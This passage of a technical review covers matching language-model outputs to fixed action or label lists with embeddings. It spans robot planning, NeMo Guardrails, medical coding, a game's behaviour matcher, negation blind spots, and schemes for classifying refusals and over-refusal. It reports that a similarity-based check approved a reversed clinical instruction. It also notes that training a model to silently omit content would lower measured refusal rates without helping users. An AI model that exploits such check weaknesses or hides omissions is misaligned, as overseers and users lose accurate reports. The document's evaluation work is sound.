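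The other source was plans that ended too early. This happened partly because the simulator lacks some necessary actions and objects, so nothing on the list was similar enough to the model's next phrase. For example, the mapped plan for styling hair ends once the character has picked up a comb and a brush.

Gaps in the list also affected the people who wrote plans with the same actions. One of their plans, for the task "Feed me", ends with "Eat plate". The free-text plans weren't restricted to the list, so part of the drop in correctness comes from the list rather than the matching.

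### Which parts of the method mattered

The full method also chose its example plan by similarity. For "Apply lotion", for instance, it showed the model a plan for "Shave". Huang and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and measured executability again:

| Version | Codex 12B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.57% | 73.05% |
| No mapping | 31.49% | 36.04% |
| Same example for every task | 50.86% | 60.82% |
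| Mapping only after the whole plan is written | 55.19% | 40.10% |

For GPT-3, mapping a plan after it was finished was only about four points better than not mapping it at all. Each mapped step has to be in the model's context before the model writes the next one. Otherwise, later steps may depend on something the mapped step doesn't do.

The choice of embedding model mattered less. Executability ranged from 67.86% to 78.57% across four sentence encoders from the BERT and RoBERTa families, and the larger version was not always better. Averaging GloVe vectors, older embeddings that give each word one fixed vector, reduced executability to about 47%. Huang and colleagues suggest that any language model trained on a reasonably large dataset can match short action phrases.

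This test can't show that the encoders preserve meaning equally well, because a wrong step may execute just as well as the right one. A second measure, overlap with the steps in human-written plans, was 21% to 25% for the four sentence encoders and 10% to 12% for GloVe. This is some evidence that the sentence encoders found better steps, but many different plans can complete the same task.

### Rejecting weak matches

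Huang and colleagues ended the plan when no permitted step was close enough, but *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) lets the model try again. It tests whether AI agents can carry out a scientific investigation. It turns a published neuroscience paper into a network of subtopics, studies and results, and the agent describes in its own words what it wants to investigate next.

The software compares this proposal only with the subtopics or studies available at that stage. If the best match is below the threshold, or is a subtopic that depends on others the agent hasn't explored yet, the agent stays where it is and receives a hint. There are four levels of hint, each closer in meaning to the intended move, and the last one states the move outright, so a rejected match uses up a turn but can't leave the agent stuck.

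Cui lets the agent explore a new subtopic, repeat the study or draw a conclusion after it sees a result. The software recognises the last two choices by matching strings, and embeds only the description of a new subtopic. Many systems could likewise use exact commands for a few fixed choices and embeddings for open-ended ones.

A threshold cannot distinguish a bad proposal from a good one that isn't on the list. An agent might suggest a sound experiment that the original scientists never ran. InquiTree has no entry for it, so the software either rejects it or matches it to a different experiment.

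*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for controlling what a chatbot does, which uses embeddings in two places. A developer writes short descriptions of user messages, such as "ask about capabilities", and specifies what the chatbot should do after each. The paper calls these descriptions canonical forms.

When a user sends a message, the software finds the most similar stored examples and puts them in the prompt. The language model then writes a canonical form for the new message. The examples guide the model's wording, but it can still write a form the developer never defined. If the form matches one of the developer's, the chatbot follows the prescribed steps; otherwise, the language model decides what to do next.

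This last rule means that NeMo Guardrails, as Rebedea and colleagues describe it, does not enforce a closed set. The rule lets a travel chatbot with instructions for booking buses handle a request for a flight. However, a message that should trigger a restriction may not do so if the model describes it in unexpected words. A system that must stay on the list needs a fixed fallback here.

Similarity matching reduces that risk. Rebedea and colleagues tested it on 226 small-talk messages with 76 intents and 231 banking messages with 77 intents. They compared exact matching of the model's canonical form with similarity matching at a threshold of 0.6. The table gives accuracy in identifying what the user wanted:

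| Model | Small talk, exact | Small talk, similarity | Banking, exact | Banking, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| dolly-v2-3b | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| falcon-7b-instruct | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Similarity matching helped most with the models that did worst under exact matching. Rebedea and colleagues observed that gpt-3.5-turbo produced a wider variety of canonical forms, so its output often had the right meaning but not the developer's wording. Similarity matching added little for models that already kept to that wording. All of these models are old, and a current one would probably copy the wording more reliably.

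With exact matching on the banking messages, text-davinci-003's score also rose with the number of stored examples, from 0.50 with one per intent to 0.65 with three and 0.77 with all of them. Showing a model how to word its answer can therefore improve the score as much as matching the answer afterwards.

### Inventing a label first

A model can also invent a label without seeing the full list. Turnbull (2026) does this in *hypothetical classifications* with searches on a furniture website that has about 500 categories. The model is given six sample categories, to show what a category looks like, and makes up a new one that fits the search. For "brown coffee table", it might write "Furniture / Living Room / Tables / Coffee", which doesn't exist. MiniLM, a small embedding model, then finds the closest real category, "Furniture / Living Room Furniture / Coffee Tables & End Tables / Coffee Tables".

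The invented label is easier to match than the search query because it has the same form as the real labels. The model also adds missing context, in this case that a coffee table is living-room furniture. The prompt stays short however long the list becomes. Willison (2026), in *Don't classify. Hallucinate!*, sees a use for this on his blog, which has 1,856 tags, probably too many to include in one prompt.

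Turnbull acknowledges that masking with the full list of categories also works, but recommends his method as an alternative that uses fewer resources and that small models can handle. He gives no accuracy figures, and his example is easy because the right category was among the six samples in the prompt.

A model that isn't given the list has no information about which distinctions the list makes. For the contract reply, it might generate "helpful but cautious". That label is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the assistant completed the task, so the software would still have to choose between "comply" and "comply in part". Giving the model a few entries helps it match their form, but doesn't help it distinguish between the entries it wasn't given.

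### Making a shortlist and choosing from it

Embeddings can also narrow a long list to a few candidates and leave the decision to a language model:

1. Embed the case, or the model's free description of it.
2. Find the k nearest entries.
3. Put those entries and their definitions in a prompt, and have a language model choose one of them or none.

The shortlist is small enough for masking or label scoring to enforce the choice. As with a hierarchical list, the success rates of the two stages multiply. If the shortlist contains the right entry in 95% of cases and the model picks it in 90% of those cases, the system is right 85.5% of the time. A longer shortlist raises the first rate but may lower the second.

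*Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) provides a direct comparison with plain nearest-neighbour mapping in medical coding. The study used 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions and ICPC-2, a primary care classification with about 1,300 categories. Its search engine held embeddings of 73,563 phrases, including technical terms, everyday words and abbreviations, each linked to a code.

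Taking the code of the nearest phrase gave an F1 of 0.8044. De Almeida and colleagues then had 33 language models each choose a code from the search results. The best, gpt-4.5-preview, reached 0.8737 when it chose from 100 results. Five small models scored below the nearest-phrase method at every shortlist length, and GPT-4o did so with 10, 20 or 50 results.

The length of the shortlist made little difference to strong models. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.8693 with 10 results and 0.8734 with 100, but the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 0.5117 to 0.1308.

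These F1 scores look higher than the corresponding accuracy. Under the study's formula, a method that always answers and is right 67% of the time scores about 0.80. The language models could also return an empty answer, which the formula doesn't penalise when the search results contain no correct code. The plain method had no threshold, so it couldn't decline to answer, and some of the language models' advantage may come from this difference.

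De Almeida and colleagues also describe an earlier system, Infer-Retrieve-Rank, that adds a step like Turnbull's at the start. A language model first generates candidate terms, then a search finds similar entries, and a language model ranks them. Infer-Retrieve-Rank outperformed specialised models on three benchmarks with very long lists.

### Shortlists from labelled examples

A shortlist can also come from similar cases that people have already labelled. *From Nearest Neighbors to LLMs* (Bougiatiotis and Paliouras, 2025) did this for a competition to sort computational linguistics papers into 181 categories on three levels, with several categories per paper. For each new paper, the software finds the 19 most similar of 1,050 labelled papers and collects their categories. Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, then chooses from those categories.

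The table gives results on the validation set. Unlike macro-F1, micro-F1 pools all the labelling decisions, so common categories dominate it.

| Method | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among the nearest papers, no language model | 0.564 | 0.196 |
| Gemma with all 181 categories | 0.443 | 0.310 |
| Gemma with the neighbours' categories | 0.498 | 0.330 |
| The same, with a count for each category | 0.580 | 0.366 |
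| The same, with missing parent categories added | 0.655 | 0.389 |

The vote did well on common categories and badly on rare ones, because a rare category seldom appears often enough among the neighbours to win. Gemma was better at recognising rare categories. Shortening the list raised Gemma's macro-F1 by only 0.020, and showing how many neighbours had each category added another 0.036. The last gain came from a simple rule that added the broader category whenever the model chose only a narrow one.

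The final system won the competition with a reported macro-F1 of 0.661 on the test set. That is far above its validation macro-F1 of 0.389 and close to its validation micro-F1 of 0.655, so the competition may have calculated the score differently.

### Entries that similarity can't separate

Some entries are so alike that only a rule can distinguish them. ISCO-88, an international classification of occupations, has one code for bookkeepers and another for accounting and bookkeeping clerks. Their tasks are very similar, but they differ in skill level, which job descriptions often don't state. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) explains that such codes have almost the same embeddings, so the system it describes needs a language model to apply the coding rules.

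The system retrieves 30 entries by embedding distance. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reduces these to five and then chooses one, following rules like those that human coders use. The system runs this five times and takes the majority answer. On 36,062 job descriptions, it matched the human coders in 42.6% of cases. Two human coders agree in 51% to 56% of cases, and earlier automatic tools reached 17% to 26% on data unlike their training data.

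Researchers use these codes to estimate which hazards people were exposed to at work. The system was 89.9% to 98.6% accurate for this purpose, presumably in part because similar jobs often have similar hazards. Confusing two close entries does little harm when both lead to the same result.

Differences in detail cause similar trouble. Purja Pun, Obst and colleagues (2026), in *On embedding-based automatic mapping of clinical classification system*, describe differences in detail and wording as persistent problems when embeddings are used to match medical classifications, and add a language model's reasoning to the embeddings to deal with both. In the running example, "The assistant declined" will still be closer to one of the two refusal entries, although the sentence gives no reason to prefer either. A language model that sees both definitions can answer that neither fits.

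A language model doesn't have to check every case. *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026) describes a system for coding diagnoses in which a trained classifier proposes the candidates. The system called a language model for only 31.97% of cases. Its accuracy on the test set was 83.19%, compared with 74.32% for the baseline classifier and 81.01% for GPT-5.6 Sol coding every diagnosis directly. The same division could work with embeddings if the software accepts clear matches and sends the rest to a language model.

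## Whether the nearest behaviour means the same

Accepting clear matches automatically is safe only if highly similar entries and free outputs have the same meaning. Guo and colleagues tested the matcher in their multiplayer game, and some wrong matches scored higher than right ones.

Each of the game's 378 behaviours can include an animation, dialogue, movement and a change in how two characters relate to each other. The behaviours form three pools: 258 ways of talking to another character, 90 gestures towards another character, and 30 things a character can do alone.

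When a character acts towards someone else, the language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) chooses a talking behaviour and a gesture by name. The software then uses embeddings to match each name to a behaviour in the right pool. When a character acts alone, the software matches a free description of the intent directly to a behaviour. It uses the same embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, in both cases. For each behaviour, it embeds only the name.

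### The 100 test phrases

Guo and colleagues wrote 100 short descriptions of what a character might want to do. Some were close paraphrases of a behaviour's name, others were indirect or ambiguous, and a few were requests that no behaviour could meet. For each description, one person judged, yes or no, whether the nearest behaviour was a reasonable way to carry it out.

| Pool | Behaviours | Nearest was acceptable | 95% interval | One of the nearest three was acceptable |
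|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | 258 | 39 of 45 (87%) | 74–94% | 43 of 45 |
| Gestures | 90 | 19 of 30 (63%) | 46–78% | 23 of 30 |
| Alone | 30 | 21 of 25 (84%) | 65–94% | 21 of 25 |

Guo and colleagues do not report intervals. The intervals in the table come from applying Wilson's formula for proportions to their counts, and they are wide because the samples are small.

The phrases are also not a random sample of what the matcher will receive, as the intervals require, because the researchers knew the list when they wrote them. The researchers warn that real accuracy may be lower. For talking and gestures, however, it may be higher, because in the live game the language model has already picked a name from the pool, which is probably easier to match than a free description.

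### What the wrong matches lost

The match between "comfort a friend who seems sad" and "Express sadness/disappointment" confused who was feeling what.

Another match kept the subject but changed the purpose. The matcher turned "check in on how someone is feeling emotionally" into "Challenge someone's feelings", so a character meant to offer support would start an argument.

When a gesture's meaning changed, it usually changed in degree. "Give them a warm smile" led to an intimate gesture, "pat them gently on the shoulder" to touching the other character's neck, and "blow a kiss at them" to "Run your thumb across their lips". All of these are friendly or affectionate, but not interchangeable.

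Guo and colleagues mark one match as acceptable even though it reverses the meaning. It pairs the phrase "express that I agree with what they said" with the behaviour "Express disagreement/disapproval". The mark is probably an annotator's slip or a misprint. If the total of 39 includes it, the correct count for talking is 38 of 45, or 84%. They also accept "Teach Knowledge" for "ask them about their future goals and dreams", although asking and teaching are different. A second annotator might have questioned both matches.

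The same confusions can occur with the six-entry list. Suppose a user asks whether passengers can take a knife onto a plane, and the assistant says they are not permitted to. The right entry is "comply", because the assistant answered the question. But a description such as "The assistant said it is not permitted" shares its main words with "refuse as not permitted", and the embedding may not show that the ban applies to the passenger rather than to the assistant.

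### Why no threshold separates them

Here are some of the published matches, in order of similarity:

| Intent | Nearest behaviour | Cosine | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| blow a kiss at them | Run your thumb across their lips | 0.71 | wrong |
| take a photo with them | an explicit photo | 0.636 | wrong |
| read a book quietly | Read a book | 0.634 | right |
| express that I agree with what they said | Express disagreement/disapproval | 0.56 | marked right |
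| ask them about their future goals and dreams | Teach Knowledge | 0.42 | marked right |
| comfort a friend who seems sad | Express sadness/disappointment | 0.42 | wrong |
| teleport to a different dimension | Jump | 0.25 | wrong |

Any threshold low enough to accept "Read a book" would also accept the kiss and the photo. A threshold of 0.75 would reject everything in the table and keep four other published matches, all correct, with scores from 0.79 to 0.86. But the average similarity for the talking phrases was only 0.64, so the game would fall back on its default action for many intents it now handles correctly.

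Average similarity doesn't show which pool is more reliable either. It was higher for gestures (0.68) than for talking, even though the matcher was right far less often on gestures.

In the pool of things a character does alone, all four failures were requests for actions the pool did not contain, such as flying or breathing fire, and the game's threshold caught only one of them. The other 21 phrases all got an acceptable match, so the problem in this pool was coverage.

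### Removing the explicit behaviours

Many gestures became too intimate, but deleting the most explicit entries lowered accuracy. When Guo and colleagues removed the 20 gestures at the highest of the game's three content levels and ran the same 30 phrases again, accuracy fell from 63% to 53%.

The matcher chose a different gesture for seven phrases. Some of the deleted entries involved grabbing another character's body, and the annotator had considered them reasonable for "push them away forcefully" and "grab their arm to stop them". With those entries gone, the nearest gestures were intimate ones from the middle content level, which fit the phrases worse. Gestures involving physical contact lie close together in the embedding space at every level, so deleting one level still leaves many unsuitable gestures nearby.

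The drop is three phrases out of 30, which could be chance, but the deletion clearly did not solve the problem. Average similarity fell only slightly, from 0.68 to 0.665, so the scores gave little sign that the matches had become worse.

Deleting entries still stops characters from performing them, but it does nothing to make the matcher choose well among the rest.

### Steering a character

Players can also type a short suggestion for what their character should do next. Guo and colleagues tested this with 30 suggestions of their own, and one person judged whether the character followed each one fully, partly or not at all. The character at least partly followed 26 of the 30 (87%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 95%).

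All four failures were among the ten suggestions for something the character would do alone. The 20 suggestions about another character all worked, 15 fully and five partly.

When the player suggests an action towards someone else, the language model uses the suggestion to pick two behaviours and write the dialogue, so good dialogue can make up for a poor match. In one case, the player wanted the character to ask someone to share something personal. The game chose "Reveal vulnerabilities", which seems to make the character do the sharing, but the dialogue was "Tell me something real about yourself." When the player suggests an action the character does alone, the result depends entirely on one embedding match in a pool of 30.

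### Why opposites lie close together

An embedding model learns from texts that people treat as related, and statements with opposite meanings usually are related. People say "I agree" and "I disagree" in the same conversations, with much the same words around them. This closeness is useful for a search engine, because someone who looks up whether a drug causes headaches also wants the pages that say it doesn't.

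The usual tests of similarity also give topic a lot of weight. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes a common human rating scale that gives two texts some credit just for sharing a topic and has no rule for negation.

Cao measured the effect on ten embedding models. A program negated sentences from a standard collection, turning, for example, "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". The test was whether each model placed the original sentence closer to a human-written paraphrase than to its negation. Eight recent models did so in 77% of cases on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The model the game uses scored 71%.

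A second test combined negation with opposites. For "The request is allowed", a model would have to choose "The request is not forbidden" over sentences such as "The request is not allowed". The eight recent models averaged 59%, but the game's model scored 31%, no better than guessing among the three options (33%).

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives one example in which a negated sentence was closer to the original than a version that kept the meaning. The original was a long sentence saying that additional funding "may be available" for research grants. Changing this to "may not be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, while changing it to "may very well be available" gave 0.96.

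### The part played by wording

In that example, the faithful version adds two words and the negated one adds only one. Most tests of negation have the same imbalance, because people negate a sentence by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by replacing many. A high score for the negated version may therefore come from the words it shares with the original.

Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, report figures that fit this explanation. They measured the angle between the embeddings of an original sentence and a changed version, where a smaller angle means greater similarity. For the model SBERT, the average angle was 27 degrees when one word was replaced with its opposite, 38 degrees when a negation was added, and 43 degrees for paraphrases, which kept the meaning. But replacing one word with a synonym gave an average of only 18 degrees,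 so SBERT did separate synonyms from opposites to some extent when a single word changed.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, designed a test to separate wording from meaning. Each of 20 starting sentences has four variants, one for each combination of same or opposite meaning with similar or different wording. The test can therefore compare a paraphrase with a reversal that shares about as many words with the original.

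Frias tested nine set-ups, based on seven embedding models, on two tasks. The results were measured with AUROC, which here is the chance that a paraphrase (a text with the same meaning) scores higher than a reversal (a text with the opposite meaning). In ordinary writing, reversals reuse most of the words and paraphrases reuse few. When Frias imitated this pattern by comparing only such pairs, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of set-up and task, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase.

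When Frias balanced the wording, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. For the hardest pairs, where paraphrases and reversals both kept most of the original words, the two best models reached 0.79 to 0.90. These models represent the difference between a statement and its opposite, but cosine similarity depends so heavily on shared wording that it usually hides this difference.

Studies of models that match text to images or recordings also found problems with negation. For images, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" to a phrase shifted its embedding in a fairly consistent direction, but the matching step made poor use of that information. For recordings, *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that negating a sound in the text moved the embedding much less than naming a different sound. A search for recordings without a certain sound still ranked recordings that contained it higher.

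Frias also tested a working system's check, which flags a rewritten instruction if its similarity to the original is below 0.60. The check accepted all 15 faithful rewrites and all 56 that broke the meaning. One of the 56 changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants who report chest tightness, and it scored 0.96.

This check did even worse on changes from "must" to "should" and on changed quantities than it did on negation, so it may also fail to distinguish list entries such as "comply" and "comply in part". However, Frias's sets were small, and the instructions all came from one project.

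The findings about wording suggest giving opposite behaviours in a list parallel names, such as "Express agreement" and "Express disagreement". A free output will then share about as many words with one name as with the other, so the match can depend more on meaning. This would help only if the embedding model represents the difference between the two. It would not solve the problem of choosing a threshold, because in Frias's test the best threshold for similarly worded pairs typically differed by 0.26 from the best one for differently worded pairs.

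### Reweighting an embedding

If an embedding contains information about negation, software can give that information more weight without retraining the model. Cao's method does this with examples that each consist of a text, a paraphrase and a negated version.

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each number in the embeddings. For each position k, the software calculates how much larger the term is for the paraphrase than for the negated version, and averages this difference over all the examples. The position then gets the weight

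wₖ = exp(a × v̄ₖ) / (sum of exp(a × v̄ⱼ) over all positions j)

Here v̄ₖ is the average difference, scaled so that the largest is 1, and a controls how strongly the weights differ. The software multiplies every embedding by these weights before it calculates similarities.

The made-up refusal embeddings from the beginning show the effect. The free output "I'm not allowed to help with that" was (3, 4), the right entry "refuse as not permitted" was (4, 3), and the wrong entry "refuse as not able" was (5, 12). The wrong entry won, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 against 0.96 for the right one. The first position contributes 12/25 = 0.48 to the right entry's similarity and 15/65 = 0.23 to the wrong entry's, so it deserves more weight. Doubling the first number in all three vectors gives (6, 4), (8, 3) and (10, 12), and the right entry now wins by 0.97 to 0.96.

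The gains are less clear-cut with real embeddings. On the test that combined negation with opposites, weights learned from 200 examples raised the average score of the eight recent models from 59% to 74%. The game's model rose from 32% to 45%, and using 1,000 examples raised it only to 46%.

Choosing a better embedding model made a bigger difference. One model with seven billion parameters, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, scored 82% without reweighting and 87% with it.

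The examples also have to resemble the task. When Cao applied the weights from simple negations to the harder test, the gain was only about two points. A game would therefore need examples of its own mistakes, such as friendly gestures paired with intimate ones. Cao did not test whether reweighting helps with degree or with who feels what.

### Possible actions are not always neighbours

An action can be close in meaning to what the model wrote and still be impossible at that moment. In *Grounded Decoding*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023) examined this for a simulated robot that moves objects on a table. They listed every meaningful instruction of the form "pick x and place it on y" and used a model of the robot's abilities to estimate which ones the robot could carry out in each of four scenes. When they plotted the instructions by their embeddings, the feasible ones did not always form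 clusters.

This evidence is only a t-SNE plot of embeddings from BERT, an older model, and t-SNE distorts distances when it reduces long vectors to two dimensions. But the result is what one would expect. "Pick up the red block" and "pick up the blue block" are almost the same sentence, and an embedding of the text alone cannot contain information about which blocks are in the scene.

Their system therefore gets its feasibility estimate from a separate source. At each token, it multiplies the language model's probability by this estimate of whether the robot can carry out the instruction so far. SayCan combines the two in a similar way, but only after the language model has scored every complete action on the list.

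The same approach can enforce safety rules. In one group of tasks, the robot had to pack boxes without touching hazardous objects, so a rule gave a near-zero score to any instruction that mentioned a knife or something red. With this rule and the other estimates, the robot succeeded in 79% of attempts, compared with 11% when it followed the language model alone.

A system that maps free text to behaviours can likewise remove impossible or forbidden entries before it looks for the nearest one. The risk, as the gesture test shows, is that if the best entry has been removed, the matcher returns the next nearest, however poor. Something else therefore has to check that the match makes sense.

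### Examples instead of names

The game's behaviour names are often only two or three words long, so storing typical phrases with them would give the matcher more text to compare. If "Comfort someone" also had the phrase "put an arm round a friend who is crying", an intent about a sad friend would be less likely to be matched to "Express sadness/disappointment".

Guo and colleagues didn't try this, so their results don't show how much it would help. It should help more with differences in degree and purpose than with opposites, because "I think you're right" and "I don't think you're right" will be close together even as examples. Examples also can't help if the list has no behaviour for blowing a kiss.

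Developers can also retrain the embedding model. Guo and colleagues suggest training it on pairs of gestures it confuses, so that their embeddings move further apart. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) applies a similar idea to negation and hedged statements. The game's developers propose this training only as future work.

### Separate pools

Another option is to divide the list so that opposite entries are never candidates for the same match. For instance, the software first decides whether an intent is friendly or hostile, then looks for the nearest entry only in that group. With the six entries, it could first decide whether the assistant refused.

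The game already has a filter of this kind. If a character is happy, the software removes behaviours that express sadness or anger before it looks for a match. This could prevent a happy character from expressing sadness when it should comfort a friend. But the filter uses the character's own mood, so it may not help when the character is sad too. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot represent mixed feelings or the relationship between two characters, and they did not measure how matching changes without the filter.

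They also propose sorting gestures into broad families and then matching within one family, but the match will be wrong if the wrong family is chosen first.

Dividing by polarity also fails to prevent some errors. A warm smile and an intimate touch are both friendly, so they would stay in the same pool.

### Checking the match for entailment

A developer can check the match afterwards with an entailment model instead of changing how the software finds it. Unlike an embedding model, an entailment model processes two texts together. It predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

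"The character reads a book quietly" implies "The character reads a book", so the software would accept that match. "The character agrees" contradicts "The character expresses disagreement", so it would reject that one. Comforting a sad friend doesn't imply expressing one's own sadness, so it should reject that match too. The implication has to run from the free output to the entry, which can be more general than the output but should not add anything to it.

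Frias reports how an entailment model performed on the rewritten instructions, along with two repairs based on embeddings. One replaced the embedding model with the best one from the balanced test. The other combined cosine similarity with a measure of how many words the two texts shared. Frias used two sets of instructions, the second written in a separate session without access to the first. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

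| Repair | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Better embedding model | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Similarity combined with shared words | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Entailment model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The entailment model looked promising on the first set but was close to guessing on the second. The second set had only 30 altered and 10 faithful instructions, and the model's 95% interval ran from 0.36 to 0.71. That interval rules out reliable performance on those instructions, but not a modest benefit.

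Short descriptions of behaviour may be easier to check than instructions with conditions and quantities. Anyone who wants to use an entailment check on them should test it on phrases from someone who did not help build it, because each repair that worked on the first set failed on the second.

### Letting a language model choose

The best-supported fix is to use embeddings only to make a shortlist and have a language model choose from it. The medical coding study did this, and the strongest models did better than taking the nearest phrase. Guo and colleagues did not test a shortlist in the game.

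By their counts, however, a language model that always picked an acceptable behaviour from a shortlist of the nearest three, when there was one, would raise the score for talking from 39 to 43 out of 45, and for gestures from 19 to 23 out of 30. The remaining seven gesture phrases had no acceptable option among the nearest three, so they would need a longer shortlist or new behaviours. For actions a character does alone, the score would not rise, because the shortlist contained nothing suitable for the four failures.

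Some evidence suggests that language models handle opposites better in this setting. In five of the steering cases, Guo and colleagues replaced the player's suggestion with an opposing one, such as pushing back on someone's view instead of complimenting an achievement. The behaviours and the dialogue followed the new suggestion all five times. The language model had picked the behaviours by name, and embeddings were used only to find those names.

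A pool of 30 entries doesn't need a shortlist, since all the names fit in a short prompt. The language model could choose among them directly, with masking to restrict its output to the list. If the list also included "none of these", the model could choose that for requests to fly or breathe fire, which the similarity threshold failed to reject.

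## Sorting refusals into fixed categories

Two careful readers may disagree about whether a reply is a refusal. Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a complaint to a landlord and find the landlord's home address. The assistant answers, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with this. Sharing a private address could put someone at risk." It then writes the complaint in full.

The assistant apologises and declines, but still gives the user half of what they wanted. It could also have written the complaint without mentioning the address, or suggested contacting the letting agency. If it had said only "I can't help with that", the user would not know why. Even when an assistant gives a reason, something else may have caused the refusal.

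### What the published lists record

Von Recum and colleagues separate things a model should not do from things it cannot do, and then divide each group further:

| Group | Category | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Should not | Chain of command | Something the developer's instructions forbid |
| Should not | Legal compliance | Tips for shoplifting |
| Should not | Information hazards | How to create a dangerous virus |
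| Should not | Intellectual property | The full lyrics of a song |
| Should not | Privacy | A mayor's personal phone number |
| Should not | Unsafe for work | An explicit story |
| Cannot | Modalities | A drawing, from a text-only model |
| Cannot | Skill level | The product of two large numbers |
| Cannot | Knowledge cutoff | An event after the training data ends |
| Cannot | Unknown information | The colour of Alexander the Great's eyes |
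| Cannot | Training data limits | The exact model number of a laptop |
| Cannot | Missing context | The nearest restaurant, with no location given |
| Cannot | Missing identity | The model's favourite colour |
| Cannot | Invalid premise | The date of the unicorn invasion |

Von Recum and colleagues' numbered list has 16 items because it also includes "not a refusal" and an exception for tasks such as translating the user's own text. They gave up on mutually exclusive categories because someone can almost always construct a request that belongs to several, so annotators can choose more than one. For example, a request for a graphic image may break a content rule and also be beyond a text-only model's abilities.

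Li and colleagues label compliance, the stated reason and phrasing in three separate layers. A refusal is explicit if it directly negates the action, as in "I won't write that", and implicit otherwise. Annotators also mark any of 11 features, such as an apology, criticism of the request or an offer of other help.

Most of von Recum and colleagues' "should not" categories describe the subject of the request, while Li and colleagues classify refusals by the reason given in the reply. If an assistant declines to write an explicit story, saying it would degrade someone, the refusal counts as unsafe content in the first scheme and as ethics in the second. Von Recum and colleagues considered a category for ethical objections but dropped it because it overlapped too much with the others. In Li and colleagues' data, ethical reasons were the most common, at 70% of refusals, compared with 23% that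 gave no reason, 6% that cited policy and 1% that claimed a lack of ability.

The two refusal entries in the running example would therefore cover only 7% of those refusals, although everyday requests would probably produce more claims of inability than these harmful prompts did.

The third layer can show problems that a reason alone would not reveal. Replies about suicide and self-harm showed more empathy than replies on other subjects, but around 40% still condemned the request. The empathy label can also mislead, because it covers a reply that declined to explain how to paralyse someone with a knife and then suggested that the user see a mental health professional. Li and colleagues point out that such concern can come across as a judgement of the user.

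Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, use a much coarser scheme from OR-Bench, a benchmark for mistaken refusals. It has three classes:

- A **direct answer** is any direct attempt to respond to the question.
- A **direct refusal** states that the model cannot or will not answer.
- An **indirect refusal** offers alternative suggestions without answering.

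The two refusal classes overlap. For example, "I can't give you the landlord's address, but here is the agency's" fits both. Such replies are common. In Li and colleagues' data, 90% of refusals were explicit and 39% supplied some alternative content, so at least 29% had both features. A judge's choice between the two classes doesn't affect the total number of refusals, but it could greatly change the share counted as indirect.

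"Indirect" also differs from Li and colleagues' "implicit". They count "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that" as implicit because it doesn't directly negate the action. That sentence is a direct refusal in the three-class scheme.

### The landlord reply in each scheme

The reply about the landlord gets a different label in each scheme, and each label leaves something out:

| Scheme | Label | What the label leaves out |
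|---|---|---|
| Cannot or should not | Privacy | The complaint, which the assistant did write |
| Three layers | Partial compliance | The apology, the refusal and the reason |
| Three classes | Direct refusal or direct answer | Either the complaint or the refusal |
| The six entries | Comply in part | The reason |

Von Recum and colleagues count partial refusals as refusals, so a reply that answers part of a request gets the same category as one that provides nothing. Li and colleagues fill in the second and third layers only when a reply provides nothing the user asked for, so their figures for reasons and apologies leave out partial refusals.

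The reply fits two definitions in the three-class scheme, because the assistant says it can't help but attempts part of the task. It doesn't fit "indirect refusal", because the user requested the complaint rather than being offered it as an alternative.

If the assistant had written the complaint but silently left out the address, Li and colleagues would still call this partial compliance, but in the three-class scheme it would probably count as a direct answer. Von Recum and colleagues would exclude it, because they treat an incomplete answer without an explicit refusal as a malfunction. If a developer trained a model to leave things out silently instead of declining, its refusal rate would drop in both the three-class scheme and von Recum and colleagues' scheme, although users would get no more help.

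### The stated reason and the actual one

Short refusals often give no clue to the reason. Von Recum and colleagues' category guide uses "I can't help with that", with or without "Sorry", as an example for five of the six "should not" categories. Annotators have to infer the category from the request or, for chain of command, from the developer's instructions. Li and colleagues would record all five as refusals without a reason, which avoids guessing but doesn't help a developer find out which rule caused the refusal.

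When a reply gives several reasons, Li and colleagues' annotators choose the one closest to the phrase that declines the request. They don't count openings such as "As an AI" as reasons. To use two invented refusals, they would label "This would be cruel. My guidelines rule it out, so I can't write it" as policy, and "My guidelines rule it out. This would be cruel, so I can't write it" as ethics. The rule helps annotators agree, but the order of two sentences is weak evidence of which reason mattered.

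The stated reasons for refusals also depend heavily on the model. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 both refused most of the same 200 prompts, but GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. This difference probably reflects how their developers trained them to phrase refusals more than what the users wanted.

A developer can look for the cause of a refusal by changing one part of the request at a time. If a text-only model declines to draw a graphic image, the developer can ask it for a harmless drawing and then for a graphic description in words. Refusing the harmless drawing would show that the format alone is enough to cause a refusal, and refusing the description would show the same for the content. If the model refuses both, either label would be correct but incomplete.

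### How well people agree

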